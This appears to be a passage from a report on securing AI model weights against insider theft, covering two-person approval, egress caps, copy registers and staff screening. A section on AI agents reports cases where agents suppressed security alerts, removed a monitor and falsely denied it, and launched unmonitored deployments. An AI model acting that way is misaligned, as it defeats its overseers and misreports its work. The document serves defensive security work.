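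These controls slow recovery from outages. Suppose a service earns $1 million an hour and has 12 serious outages a year, and finding an approver and working within the limits adds 20 minutes to each. The developer loses four hours of service a year, or $4 million. On the earlier assumption that a theft would cost the company $300 million, the controls would have to cut the annual chance of theft by about 1.3 percentage points to justify that loss. A developer can reduce the loss by keeping an approver on call at all hours, which removes most of the 20-minute delay.

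At RAND's fifth security level, staff may never break a security rule, even while the system is down. A hospital or power company that relied on the model might find that hard to accept. Most developers will settle for something less strict, but they should decide before an outage which rules staff may relax, and whether those include the rules protecting the keys to the weights. An engineer under pressure to restore service is in a poor position to make that decision.

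## Requiring a second person for copies and for changes to the controls

Restricted tools can do most of the work that engineers once did by opening or copying checkpoints themselves. A few tasks, such as sending a complete model to a new site, still need unusual permissions, and someone has to be able to change the tools. A developer can use multi-party authorization for these actions, so that the software runs them only after one or more people other than the requester approve.

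Multi-party authorization is one way to separate duties. Another is to split a task permanently, as when one team holds the encrypted files and another controls the keys. A permanent split is easy to run because nobody has to wait for someone else's approval. But some actions consist of a single command and can't be split this way. For these, the developer can let only a program run the command and require two people to authorize each use.

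### From request to record

Suppose a storage engineer needs a copy of a checkpoint at a new data centre. The engineer submits a request that names the checkpoint, the destination and the hours during which the copy may run. The system should cancel the approval if anyone changes any of these details.

The engineer also has to give a reason. An approver can do little with a reason like "maintenance", but a link to the site's opening schedule lets them check that the site is ready and needs the whole model.

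The system then assigns an approver who is on duty, works on a different team, and doesn't report to the requester. The approver reads the exact action, asks about anything unclear, and approves or refuses it with a personal hardware key.

If the approver agrees, the system makes the copy using its own account. The developer could instead give the engineer permission to copy files for an hour, but the approver would be approving whatever the engineer did in that hour.

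Finally, the system permanently records who asked, why, who approved, what ran and how much data moved. Neither person should be able to alter the record. It should include refused and withdrawn requests, because several of those from one engineer may be an early warning of theft.

### Actions that need approval

| Action | What one person could do without the rule | Suitable approver |
|---|---|---|
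| Copying a full set of weights | Create the one complete copy that a thief needs | An engineer from another infrastructure team |
| Releasing keys, or changing which machines may receive them | Make an encrypted copy readable | Someone outside the key and storage teams |
| Granting access to the weights | Give a reader's powers to anyone, including themselves | The person responsible for that model |
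| Editing code or settings that enforce limits | Remove other controls | A security engineer who can read the code |
| Changing logs or alerts | Remove the record that would identify a thief | Someone outside the logging and platform teams |

The last three actions move no weights, but they belong on the list because any of them could weaken the controls on copying.

Most software companies already ask a second engineer to review new code, so requiring approval for code changes adds less work than it seems. Review protects the weights only if the deployment system rejects software built from unreviewed code. Reviewers should also look closely at changes to the tests that check whether a control is present, since a control can disappear unnoticed once its test is removed.

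The list of actions that require a second person should stay short. It should exclude routine restarts and the release of a model through the normal pipeline to servers that already hold a copy.

### Who approves, and who runs the approval system

Approvers should come from another team. Teammates may be too lenient, as with reviews of emergency access, and here they also share the requester's deadline. Having a subordinate approve a manager's request is even worse, because refusing could harm the subordinate's career.

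An outsider may know too little to judge the request, though. The nuclear two-person rule requires the second person to understand the work, and an approver from the legal department would probably not recognize a wrong destination. Choosing approvers from other infrastructure teams is a reasonable compromise. A cluster operations engineer knows what a checkpoint is and why a site might need one, but isn't working to the storage team's deadline. For the riskiest actions, the developer can require two approvals, one from a teammate who checks the command and one from an outsider who checks the need for it.

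The people who administer the approval system should also need a second person's approval. They may be able to add approvers, exempt actions from approval, or create accounts. The system has to check that the requester and approver are different people, since someone with two accounts could otherwise approve their own request. A change to the rules should need approval under the existing rules, from someone outside the team that runs the system. The same goes for any emergency access that skips normal approval.

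Requiring a second person does not remove the need for trust altogether. Somebody installs the first version of the system, and a few people working together can usually change it. The developer can reasonably aim for a system that nobody can change alone.

### The NSA after Edward Snowden

The best-documented attempt to impose a two-person rule on computer administrators followed a theft by one of them, Edward Snowden. He was a contract systems administrator, a job much like a platform engineer's, at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. In 2013 he gave journalists classified documents about the agency's surveillance.

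That year Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, announced a "two-man rule", under which an administrator could reach or move key information only with another administrator present. LXer reported that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. Alexander also announced that the NSA would cut about 90% of its administrators. According to The Fiscal Times, it had about 1,000, and Alexander said that automating much of their work would improve security.

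Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General audited the results. The NSA had drawn up 40 measures and told Congress in June 2015 that 34 were complete. The auditors picked seven that dealt with privileged access, meaning powers beyond those of an ordinary user. They judged two effective, two partly in place and three ineffective.

Two-person access to data centres was one of the two partial successes. The auditors visited four sites and found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of them. The agency had also not extended an extra authentication step to all its high-risk administrators.

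The attempt to reduce the number of privileged users went worse. The NSA didn't know how many it had before Snowden's disclosures, and it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to count them. It withdrew access from a group of users and made them reapply with a justification. The agency reported this as a reduction, but the number then rose steadily. The figures are blacked out in the published audit, so readers can't tell how close the NSA came to Alexander's 90% reduction.

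The NSA had similar trouble with data transfer agents, the people allowed to use removable media to move data on or off its systems. They are the closest equivalent to engineers who can copy weights. The agency's list of these agents had become corrupted before the theft was discovered. In early 2014 it made everyone reapply, compared the number of requests with an earlier estimate that it couldn't support, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents kept rising for the next year.

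The auditors blamed the lack of a plan for carrying out the measures and tracking progress. A senior NSA official told them repeatedly that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. In its reply, the NSA said it had acted quickly because the matter was urgent, and had significantly reduced its risks even though no plan could eliminate them. The auditors accepted that some risks had fallen, but concluded that the effort "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats", a passage Schneier quotes in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*.

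The problem with two-person access lasted much longer. Sophos reported that the NSA's inspector general still listed it as unresolved in March 2018, and Defense One (2019) found it in a later report. *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022), a summary of the inspector general's findings, still included the problem more than eight years after Snowden's disclosures.

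An AI developer has an easier job than the NSA in one respect, because it can build an approval rule into the few systems that copy weights and release keys. The NSA's unresolved problem concerned physical access to rooms in many places. The trouble with counting also applies to a developer, because if it doesn't know how many people can copy its weights, it can't tell whether a new rule covers them all or whether the number has fallen.

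Alexander's plan to need fewer administrators was still sound. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier wrote that the best defence is to limit the number of trusted people, and warned that two-person control can double personnel costs. That estimate fits work where both people must be present throughout, but approving requests in software takes less time. If a developer handles 20 requests a week and each takes an approver 15 minutes, approvals take five hours a week.

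### What AI developers say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system close to the one above. An employee who needs access to the weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic's system has the second party approve a period of access, while the stricter design above has them approve one specified action. Anthropic says the rule makes it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account can reach the weights. It should work well for that purpose, because the attacker would have to fool another person or take over a second account. It gives less protection against a dishonest engineer with a real task to do, whom the standard leaves out of scope. The company also says the rule adds "peer review",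 which leaves open whether the second party may be on the requester's team.

Anthropic also requires additional reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, and it names a team responsible for each critical part. Every change must carry a cryptographic signature, which shows whose key signed it. Partners that run its models must use equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person.

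According to the report, these controls have exceptions and workarounds, which Anthropic said it was working to reduce. The number matters because a single exception for a busy team could exempt most of the relevant engineers from the rule. Anthropic didn't publish that number, or the share of requests that approvers refuse.

OpenAI also said in a 2024 account of its research infrastructure that access to storage containing model weights requires more than one party's approval. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of everything its AI agents do. Those measures would complement a second approver but don't replace one, since an engineer with access to the keys can get past encryption.

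### How much a second person reduces the risk

Suppose that, without a second-person rule, 40 engineers could each copy the weights alone, and that each has a 0.5% chance in any year of being willing to steal them (a figure assumed for illustration). The chance that all 40 are honest in a given year is 0.995^40, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one willing thief is about 18%.

Now suppose that every copy needs approval, and that a willing thief makes one attempt a year:

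yearly risk = chance of a willing thief × chance that the approver lets the request through

If the system assigns approvers independently, and they approve a theft only if they are willing to take part, the chance that an approver approves a theft is 0.5%. The yearly risk then falls from 18% to about 0.1%. If approvers instead approve 10% of requests without reading them, the risk is about 1.8%, even if none of them would knowingly help a thief.

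| Arrangement | Yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|
| No second person | 18% |
| Assigned approver who reads every request | 0.1% |
| Assigned approver who passes 10% unread | 1.8% |
| Assigned approver who passes 10% unread, thief tries five times | 7.4% |
| Attentive approver whom the thief chooses from the other 39 | Up to 1.7% |

In this example, inattention adds about 20 times as much risk as collusion. The ratio depends on the assumptions, but inattention will matter more whenever the share of requests that approvers approve without reading is larger than the share of approvers willing to steal, which is very likely at any company that hires carefully. If each engineer had only a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal, the risk from collusion would fall to about 0.004% a year, but the risk from inattention would still be about 0.4%.

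The fourth row shows why someone should look into every refusal. An approver who approves 10% of requests without reading them has a 90% chance of catching a single attempt, but a thief who can keep trying without consequences has a 41% chance of succeeding within five attempts.

In the last row, thieves can choose their approver. They then need only one willing colleague among the other 39, and the chance that at least two of the 40 engineers are willing is 1.7%. This is an upper limit, because willing thieves don't know who the others are, and approaching an honest colleague could expose them. But it is still a good reason to have the system assign approvers.

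The calculation leaves out deception. A thief with a plausible reason may get past even a careful approver. If approvers passed 10% of such requests unread and were fooled by half of the rest, 55% would get through and the yearly risk would be 10%. This is the best argument for limiting each approval to one exact action with a fixed destination, because an approver may be unable to judge an engineer's motives but can see whether the destination is one of the company's own sites.

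### How carefully people check

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that people who have to approve many requests look for ways to avoid doing so. Codex, the company's coding agent, by default needs its user's approval to act outside a restricted area called a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users found this frustrating and that some turned the restrictions off. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had given blanket permission for every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Others approved commands without fully understanding them, because they lacked the expertise or were tired of reviewing.

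The number of requests helps explain this. In one illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed the user's approval, and a separate AI reviewer found a reason to refuse only seven of those. Someone who reads a hundred requests and finds one worth refusing will start to skim.

Reviews of new code seem to have comparable faults. Vaughan (2026), a blogger on coding agents, describes a study that found "smells", or signs of poor reviewing practice, in 69–76% of reviews by people alone and 78–94% of reviews that involved AI. The study also linked worse quality to having the same few people do most of the reviewing. "Smell" is a broad term, so these figures don't show how often reviewers approve code without reading it.

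Codex users were also judging their own agents' work, often on small tasks. Someone asked to approve a copy of a company's most valuable model would presumably take more care. Trębacz and colleagues give no rate for careless approval, and the 10% in the calculation could be too high or too low.

The most effective way for a developer to keep approvers attentive is probably to send them fewer requests, by building tools for routine work so that a request for a full copy remains unusual. The approval form should show the action in plain terms, with the destination and amount of data at the top. Nobody should be able to approve a whole class of actions in advance, as the Codex users did with "python". Pairs should change often, and no small group should handle most requests.

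Approvers also need time to check requests and permission to refuse them. If a manager complains whenever an approval takes more than five minutes, approvers will stop asking questions. A developer can make refusal easier by treating it as an ordinary part of the process and having a second approver available to hear appeals.

The developer can measure how carefully approvers read requests by occasionally sending a harmless test request that they should refuse, such as one for a destination that isn't on the approved list. It should tell approvers that such tests happen, since knowing this gives them a reason to read. A small number of tests can't establish much. If approvers refused all 30 test requests in a year, they might still be approving almost 10% of requests unread, because approvers who did that would have about a 4% chance of refusing all 30.

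### AI agents with an engineer's credentials

Engineers now hand much of their work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands and edit code for long periods without help. An agent often works with the credentials of the engineer who started it, so it has the same permissions as the engineer. If the access system checks only credentials, no one can tell from the logs which of them acted.

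*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations should treat AI models with authorized access as possible insider threats. The memorandum was written for the US government, which defines insider risk mainly by authorized access and harmful actions, whether or not the harm is intended. An AI model can meet both conditions. Yet most official frameworks define an insider as a person, so existing insider programmes may not cover AI. The memorandum recommends adversarial testing, continuous monitoring and controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both.

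Fear of being identified may stop an engineer, but nobody has good reason to expect it to stop an AI agent. A record that names the culprit therefore protects much less against a misbehaving agent than against an engineer, and the developer has to rely more on rules that block the action. This difference matters for job design, and Pistillo and colleagues overlook it when they call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose.

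ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, reported by OpenAI in October 2026, in which agents doing routine engineering work weakened the company's systems for detecting misbehaviour by AI. In one case, an agent treated an instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress security alerts. In the other, an agent removed a monitor while changing a program to match a reference version, then falsely denied removing it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

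Both agents were changing logs or alerts, one of the five actions that should need a second person. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that each was working with a subagent, a helper that it directed. In the first case, the subagent warned against silencing the alerts, then silenced them when the main agent ordered it to. In the second, the main agent passed on a looser version of the monitoring requirement, which both agents took as permission to drop the monitor. Neither subagent provided an independent check, because the main agent controlled what the subagent was told and what it did.

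An engineer's own agent cannot serve as the second person, because the engineer writes its instructions, chooses what information it gets, and can start it again if it refuses. Likewise, an engineer who approves a request from their own agent is approving their own request. The approval system should trace every request to the person responsible for it and require approval from someone else.

For that to work, each agent needs its own identity, linked in the records to the engineer who started it. It should have only the permissions its task requires, usually fewer than the engineer's, and they should expire when the task ends. Approvers should have to touch a hardware key, so that an agent running on their laptop can't approve requests for them. The rules also have to cover anything an agent starts. According to Zorz, OpenAI had seen several cases of a monitored agent launching an unmonitored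 deployment. The company plans to automatically terminate workloads that lack adequate monitoring.

### AI agents as approvers

An agent that the engineer doesn't control could be a more independent reviewer. It is available at any hour, doesn't get tired, and has no personal ties to the storage team. OpenAI already uses a reviewing agent at large scale in its Auto-review system, which sends each Codex action that would leave the sandbox to a separate agent. That agent approves about 99% of them. Trębacz and colleagues say the separation is useful because the main agent is optimized to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle.

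They tested the reviewer on artificial cases that it should have refused. It refused 99.3% of the cases where hidden instructions were meant to hijack the agent, and 90.3% of those where the agent went too far on its own, for example by transferring data that it shouldn't have. It let through almost 10% of the second kind, about the same share as the careless human approvers in the calculation. Trębacz and colleagues say that the system does not guarantee security and that testers found ways to mislead it. After the October incidents, OpenAI specifically instructed the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring.

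Auto-review is a poor template for approving copies of weights, because it is meant to protect users and their organization from an agent's mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorized it. When the user may be the thief, their authorization shouldn't count in favour of the request.

A reviewing agent may also share the weaknesses of the agent it checks, especially if both run on the same model. In another post, Vaughan (2026) summarizes data suggesting that AI code reviewers leave fewer comments when the same product wrote the code. Fewer comments could mean the code is better, but a developer that wants the two agents' errors to be independent has a reason to use a different model for the reviewer.

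Anthropic sensibly uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* guide likewise advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. For the five actions in the table, an agent should be able to refuse a request or flag it for closer review, but its approval shouldn't count as the second person's.

Even this limited role could backfire if people rely on the agent. Suppose an agent checks requests first and misses 60% of thefts because the thief has a plausible reason. If human approvers still approved only 10% of requests without reading them, the yearly risk in the example would fall from 1.8% to 1.1%. If they relied on the agent and approved 30% without reading them, the risk would rise to 3.3%, which is worse than having no agent. A developer can reduce that danger by showing approvers the agent's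 assessment only after they have recorded their own decision.

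## Limiting how fast data can leave and keeping count of copies

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time, whoever sends it. It helps even if a careless approver lets a dishonest request through, or an engineer finds a way to move data that nobody thought to require approval for. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it over the network.

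A cap like this suits model weights because they are so large. It would hardly protect a password or a secret document, which might take up a few kilobytes.

### How long a theft would take

The protection comes from a simple division:

time = effective size ÷ permitted rate

The effective size is the smallest amount of data that would give a thief a useful model. Suppose for now that a thief needs every byte of a model that takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB. A fast data centre link carries 100 gigabits, or 12.5 GB, a second, so a thief could copy out the whole model in 80 seconds. RAND gives the example of a server whose output is capped at 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. At that rate, the same transfer would take about 285 years.

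RAND's figure of 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes a second, but its text gives the rate as about 100 bits a second, roughly a ninth as fast. RAND probably meant bytes. An engineer who set the equipment to 100 bits a second would limit researchers to 45 KB an hour.

Many current models are larger than 1 TB. A model's size in bytes is its number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* cites Elon Musk's statements that his company's Grok-3 and Grok-4 have 3 trillion weights and that Grok-5 will have 6 trillion. At 4 to 8 bits per weight, Grok-3 and Grok-4 would be 1.5–3 TB and Grok-5 would be 3–6 TB. The commenter estimates that leading models overall are 1–10 TB. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the research organization MIRI, gives a lower minimum of hundreds of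 gigabytes for frontier models.

### Why the cap has to cover everyone together

RAND also suggests limiting each approved researcher to 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. At that rate, copying a 1 TB model would take one researcher 1,000 months, or 83 years. Using all 50 accounts would cut that to 20 months, or to two months if a tenth of the data were enough for a useful model.

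A conspiracy of 50 researchers is far-fetched, but one person could control many accounts. That person might be an outsider who stole them or a platform engineer who runs the quota system. Per-person quotas therefore limit researchers much better than they limit these engineers.

The quotas together also exceed RAND's suggested total of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. Fifty people using their full quotas would send out 600 GB a year, 60 times as much. To stay within the total, each person could send only about 17 megabytes (MB) a month. Even on the slower servers, one connection at 400 KB an hour carries 3.5 GB a year, so three would exceed the total.

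The cap therefore has to apply to total output. A developer can still give individual users generous quotas, as long as a shared limit stops all output once the total reaches the year's allowance. One careless user could then use up everyone's share, so someone has to divide up the allowance and keep part of it in reserve.

RAND's fourth security level limits the total amount of data that can leave the protected systems across all network connections to the outside world. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year but says more research is needed to set it accurately. The fifth level allows 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network by any means, including drives and paper. For a 1 TB model, that is 60% of the weights per year, far looser than the fourth level's limit, though several people must review and approve anything that leaves. The two limits would match only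 for a 12 TB model. A developer should base its cap on the size of its own models instead of copying either number.

### How small a useful copy could be

A thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight with 16 bits, but models still work fairly well with 4, so RAND advises calculating a model's size as if each weight had only 4. Many large models are also partly made up of separate sections called experts, and use only some of them for any given word. RAND warns that a portion of such a model, perhaps 25%, might be enough for dangerous capabilities.

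These reductions in size multiply. A model with 3 trillion weights takes 6 TB at 16 bits each and 1.5 TB at 4 bits. Cutting that to a quarter leaves 375 GB, one-sixteenth of the original. RAND recommends assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the stored size, and preferably less.

Developers now have more reason to choose a lower figure. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could compress weights much further than developers normally do, which could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. A cautious developer might therefore assume that a thief needs to take only 1% of the stored size. The table shows the effect of this assumption for a 3 TB model.

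| Data the thief needs | 100 gigabits a second | 1 MB a second | 50 GB a month | 30 GB a year (1% of stored size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 TB (all of it) | 4 minutes | 35 days | 5 years | 100 years |
| 300 GB (a tenth) | 24 seconds | 3.5 days | 6 months | 10 years |
| 30 GB (a hundredth) | 2.4 seconds | 8 hours | 18 days | 1 year |

How long a transfer limit needs to delay a theft depends partly on how quickly the developer would notice it. Suppose monitoring has a 2% chance each day of detecting an unauthorized transfer. A theft that takes 3.5 days has a 93% chance of finishing undetected, while one that takes six months has about a 2.5% chance. Newer models may also have surpassed the stolen one by the time a very slow theft finishes. That reduces the model's commercial value more reliably than its danger, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after better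 models appear.

A developer should base the cap on the smallest model it wants to protect. If a cluster holds a 3 TB model and a capable 100 GB model, a cap of 30 GB a year would let out 1% of the larger model or 30% of the smaller one. RAND warns that limiting output may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

### The dispute over whether caps work

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limiting output. Some thought it was extremely useful for preventing theft and need not interfere with legitimate work. Others thought it was ineffective and impossible to do without severely harming that work.

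Both views can be right for different systems. A research cluster mostly needs to send out test scores, charts and error messages, while a public service has to send answers to millions of people. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* assumes that an AI company produces about 1 TB of text a day and has a model of about the same size. A cap high enough to let all that text through would delay a theft by only one day in the worst case. Under RAND's fourth-level limit, a data centre with that much output would use up its yearly allowance in 72 minutes.

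The worst case assumes that the thief uses all the outgoing capacity, which would cut off every customer. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that even if a tight cap proves unworkable, a thief would still have to control a substantial share of the servers' outgoing capacity, which might be a serious obstacle. If a thief could use only 1% of that capacity unnoticed, the theft would take 100 days instead of one.

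Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also predicted that the most powerful model's servers would probably send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data over the model's lifetime than the model's own size. The estimate of 1 TB a day fits this prediction, since a year's output would be 365 times the size of a 1 TB model. But that ratio is still far too high for a cap of 1% or 5%.

A developer can compress answers before they cross the boundary, which allows a lower cap on outgoing data without affecting customers. This slows theft because text compresses very well and weights are generally harder to compress. If answers shrink to a tenth of their size, the cap can fall by the same factor, and a theft that would have taken one day takes ten. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes going further with the most capable models, which would only answer short questions from a weaker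 model outside the boundary. The weaker model would then write the full reply to the customer.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reaching RAND's fifth security level, proposes similar ways to reduce the data that crosses the boundary. Developers could remove a model's written reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, and move systems that need a lot of data inside the boundary. The draft is mainly for a company whose best model does research internally, so relatively little output has to leave. It assumes that the model is much larger than the output that must cross the boundary, and calls for other controls if it isn't.

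A low cap is therefore practical for training and research systems but much less so for a busy public service. The public service's machines also hold complete copies of the weights, so to protect those copies the developer has to rely more on confidential computing and on restricting what release and cluster engineers can do.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its systems, along with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It described many of the other new measures as established good practice but considered this one more unusual and experimental. Anthropic expects the limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone notices, even for an attacker who has compromised much of the company's systems. Security systems can block unusual traffic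 that suggests a theft.

To limit outgoing data, Anthropic's staff first had to find out how data was leaving. The company reported that this improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks, regardless of how low the cap was. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the controls were a step in that direction.

Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the cap. *So you think you can airgap? (No.)* (Edher, 2026), a conference talk by an infrastructure and security specialist at the company, gives a rough indication. According to a published summary, the talk compared weights of several terabytes with legitimate traffic of megabytes a second, and called a completely isolated network impractical for researchers who work remotely. At 1 MB a second, copying a full 3 TB would take 35 days, and copying a tenth of it would take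 3.5 days. If the real cap is anywhere near that, the security team would have days or weeks to respond, but the cap would not stop a theft that nobody noticed.

### Who controls the cap

Network engineers normally configure the equipment that limits traffic. In the inventory of jobs, they could change the limits but could not read or copy the weights. An engineer who could both copy the weights and change the limits could send out a 3 TB model by lifting the cap for only four minutes. The team that owns the cap should therefore have no access to the weights or their keys, and the engineers who handle weights should have no access to the equipment at the boundary.

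Raising the cap should also require approval from someone outside both teams. RAND's fourth level requires a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code through which people use the weights, so that several people have a chance to see and block a malicious change. The same delay would suit requests to raise the cap. Lowering the cap is safe enough that the security team should be able to do it immediately.

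Enforcing the limit in hardware makes the separation stronger. RAND suggests cables that can carry only a limited amount of data, and Thiergart and colleagues also require hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every attempt at detection fails. An engineer working from home can't replace a cable, but a technician in the data centre can, so the equipment belongs in a locked rack that nobody opens alone.

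Emergency access should not let engineers raise the cap, since the usual repairs don't require sending more data out of the protected systems.

### A separate route for deployments

Legitimate deployments are the hardest problem for any cap. Sending a 3 TB model to ten new sites moves 30 TB, a thousand times the yearly allowance of 30 GB. If the developer raised the cap for every release, it would often be too high to stop a theft, and the engineers who release models would in effect decide when to raise it.

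Large transfers need a separate route that opens only for an approved copy and closes once the approved number of bytes has been sent or the time limit is reached. An engineer approved to send 3 TB then can't use the same approval to send 6 TB. RAND's approval rule for new full copies also sets the number of copies in advance.

Thiergart and colleagues want these transfers to travel on encrypted physical media. They would keep each group of machines that uses the weights in a single building and forbid direct network links between groups. Nobody could then start a bulk transfer from a keyboard, but a 3 TB model fits on a pocket-sized drive, so two people should accompany the drive and the encryption key should never travel with it.

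The draft standard lists as an open question whether moving weights on drives would make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. For example, each training step for Cursor's coding model produced an update of a few gigabytes, so three or four steps would have used up a year's allowance of 10 GB. A developer that trains across sites needs a permanent link between them, and should set the link's destination in equipment that the training team can't change.

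### A register of copies

Counting copies complements the cap, because a developer can't be sure the cap covers all of its weights unless it knows where they are. Nuclear plants keep count of their nuclear material, a practice called material accounting, and the IAEA has a separate guide to using it for security. An AI developer can similarly keep a register of every authorized copy of its weights.

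| Copy | Place | Owner | Purpose | Delete by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, final version | Main storage, site 1 | Head of storage | Master copy | Review each year |
| Model A, final version | Inference cluster, site 2 | Head of inference | Public service | When the model retires |
| Model A, late checkpoint | Evaluation cluster, site 1 | Evaluation lead | Safety tests | 31 January |

Each entry should also record the file's size and fingerprint, the approval that allowed the copy, and which key decrypts it. The owner should be a named person who has to explain why the copy still exists. Most copies should have a deletion date, because people rarely remember to delete something that causes them no trouble. On that date, the developer can delete the file and, if no other copy uses the same key, destroy the key. Any fragment left on an old disk would then be unreadable.

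The tools that copy weights should add each copy to the register automatically, since engineers in a hurry will forget to. The register also has to cover converted versions, backups and update files. RAND's second security level requires developers either to prevent copies that break its storage rules or to search for them regularly. Any unregistered copy found in a search needs an explanation, even if it turns out to be from a researcher's forgotten experiment.

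To find signs of a stolen copy, the developer has to compare the register with the number of bytes the storage systems read out and the number that crossed the boundary. Different teams should take the two measurements, and someone outside both teams should compare them. If one engineer could alter both measurements, the developer would be relying on the suspect's own figures, as the plant at Luch did.

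### One week's reconciliation

Suppose a developer has four registered copies of a 3 TB model at the start of a week. Its staff make two approved copies, one for a new site and one for evaluations at an existing site, and delete an old one. The register should list five copies at the end of the week. Reads from storage should total 66 TB, with 6 TB for the two new copies and 60 TB for 20 inference servers that restarted and reloaded the model. Only the copy for the new site should have crossed the boundary. The developer has not yet set its bulk route to close once the approved number of bytes has gone through.

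| Item | Expected from the register | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copies | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Data read from storage | 66.0 TB | 67.2 TB | 1.2 TB |
| Data sent across the boundary | 3.0 TB | 4.2 TB | 1.2 TB |

The copy count balances, so a developer that only counted copies would have found nothing wrong. But measurements show that 1.2 TB left storage and crossed the boundary with no matching approval. That is 40% of the model, well above the 10% that RAND suggests treating as a useful copy.

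The investigator should find out which account sent the data, where it went, and how much the new site received. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a transfer that failed 40% of the way through and restarted from the beginning. The new site would then have received 4.2 TB, and someone should delete the unfinished file. If it received only 3 TB, the other 1.2 TB went somewhere else, and the developer should treat the gap as a theft until it has evidence otherwise.

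Developers should not ignore differences of a few percent. Network equipment adds addresses and other information to everything it sends, so its readings are usually a few percent higher than the size of the files. If a developer accepted any difference below 3% for this reason, it would miss the whole gap in this example, because 3% of the data read from storage is about 2 TB. The allowance for processing losses at Luch hid Smirnov's thefts in a similar way. The meters should count the contents of files instead, and someone should explain every remaining difference.

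The developer also has to reconcile the figures often. A fast link could carry 1.2 TB in 96 seconds, so a weekly comparison would find this transfer days too late to stop it. Closing the bulk route after 3 TB would have blocked the rest, but an interrupted transfer would then have needed a new approval. Software can compare the figures every few minutes and alert the security team while data is still moving. The developer should also add up small differences over several months, because 300 MB a day looks trivial but comes to about 110 GB in a year.

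### What the register misses

The meters count bytes without examining their content. MIRI distinguishes such limits on the amount and rate of communication from equipment that records and analyses the content. Reconciling the byte counts can't distinguish weights from ordinary results if both fit within the permitted amount. The cap has to limit how much of the weights could leave undetected this way, which is another reason to keep it low.

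Data can also leave without passing a meter, for instance on a disk that a technician removes from a rack. The developer therefore needs to count its disks as well as its files, and should match every disk that leaves the building with a record of its destruction or an approved transfer. At a partner's data centre, the partner may own the meters. The developer can ask for the readings and check them against what it sent, but it then has to trust the partner's engineers as well as its own.

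For models that already exist, a new register can list only the copies the developer finds. Some copies may have left before anyone started counting, and the first search will probably turn up files that nobody can explain. The next major model is a better place to start, because the register can include its first checkpoint and every copy made from it.

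## Screening and monitoring engineers with privileged access

Limits on copying and outgoing data apply to everyone in a given role, so a company can design them without judging anyone's character. But some people need privileged access that they could misuse. A few of them acting together could change the controls, and a thief could bribe or threaten an approver. Screening and monitoring can reduce this remaining risk. Screening covers a person's history and circumstances, and may reveal that someone is blackmailing a key administrator in time for the company to help. Monitoring covers what people do on the company's systems.

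### Screening in proportion to access

The IAEA advises nuclear plants to confirm applicants' identity, work history and qualifications, and then to assess their honesty and reliability. Assessors look for circumstances that could motivate a malicious act or expose the employee to coercion, such as debt, addiction or a grievance. Plants should repeat the assessment during employment, because these circumstances can develop later. Employees with more access and authority, such as network administrators, should face more frequent and thorough checks than those with less, such as human resources staff.

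RAND proposes something similar for AI developers. Its third security level calls for background checks on all employees, plus extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. In the earlier example, a developer that screened only the 25 people who could read the weights would miss another 45 who had some power over the weights. Screening all 70 every six months would mean 140 screenings a year.

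For its fourth security level, RAND recommends putting people with direct access to the weights in a programme comparable to the one the United States uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. The programme would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests. It says it is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, but that at least some forms deter it.

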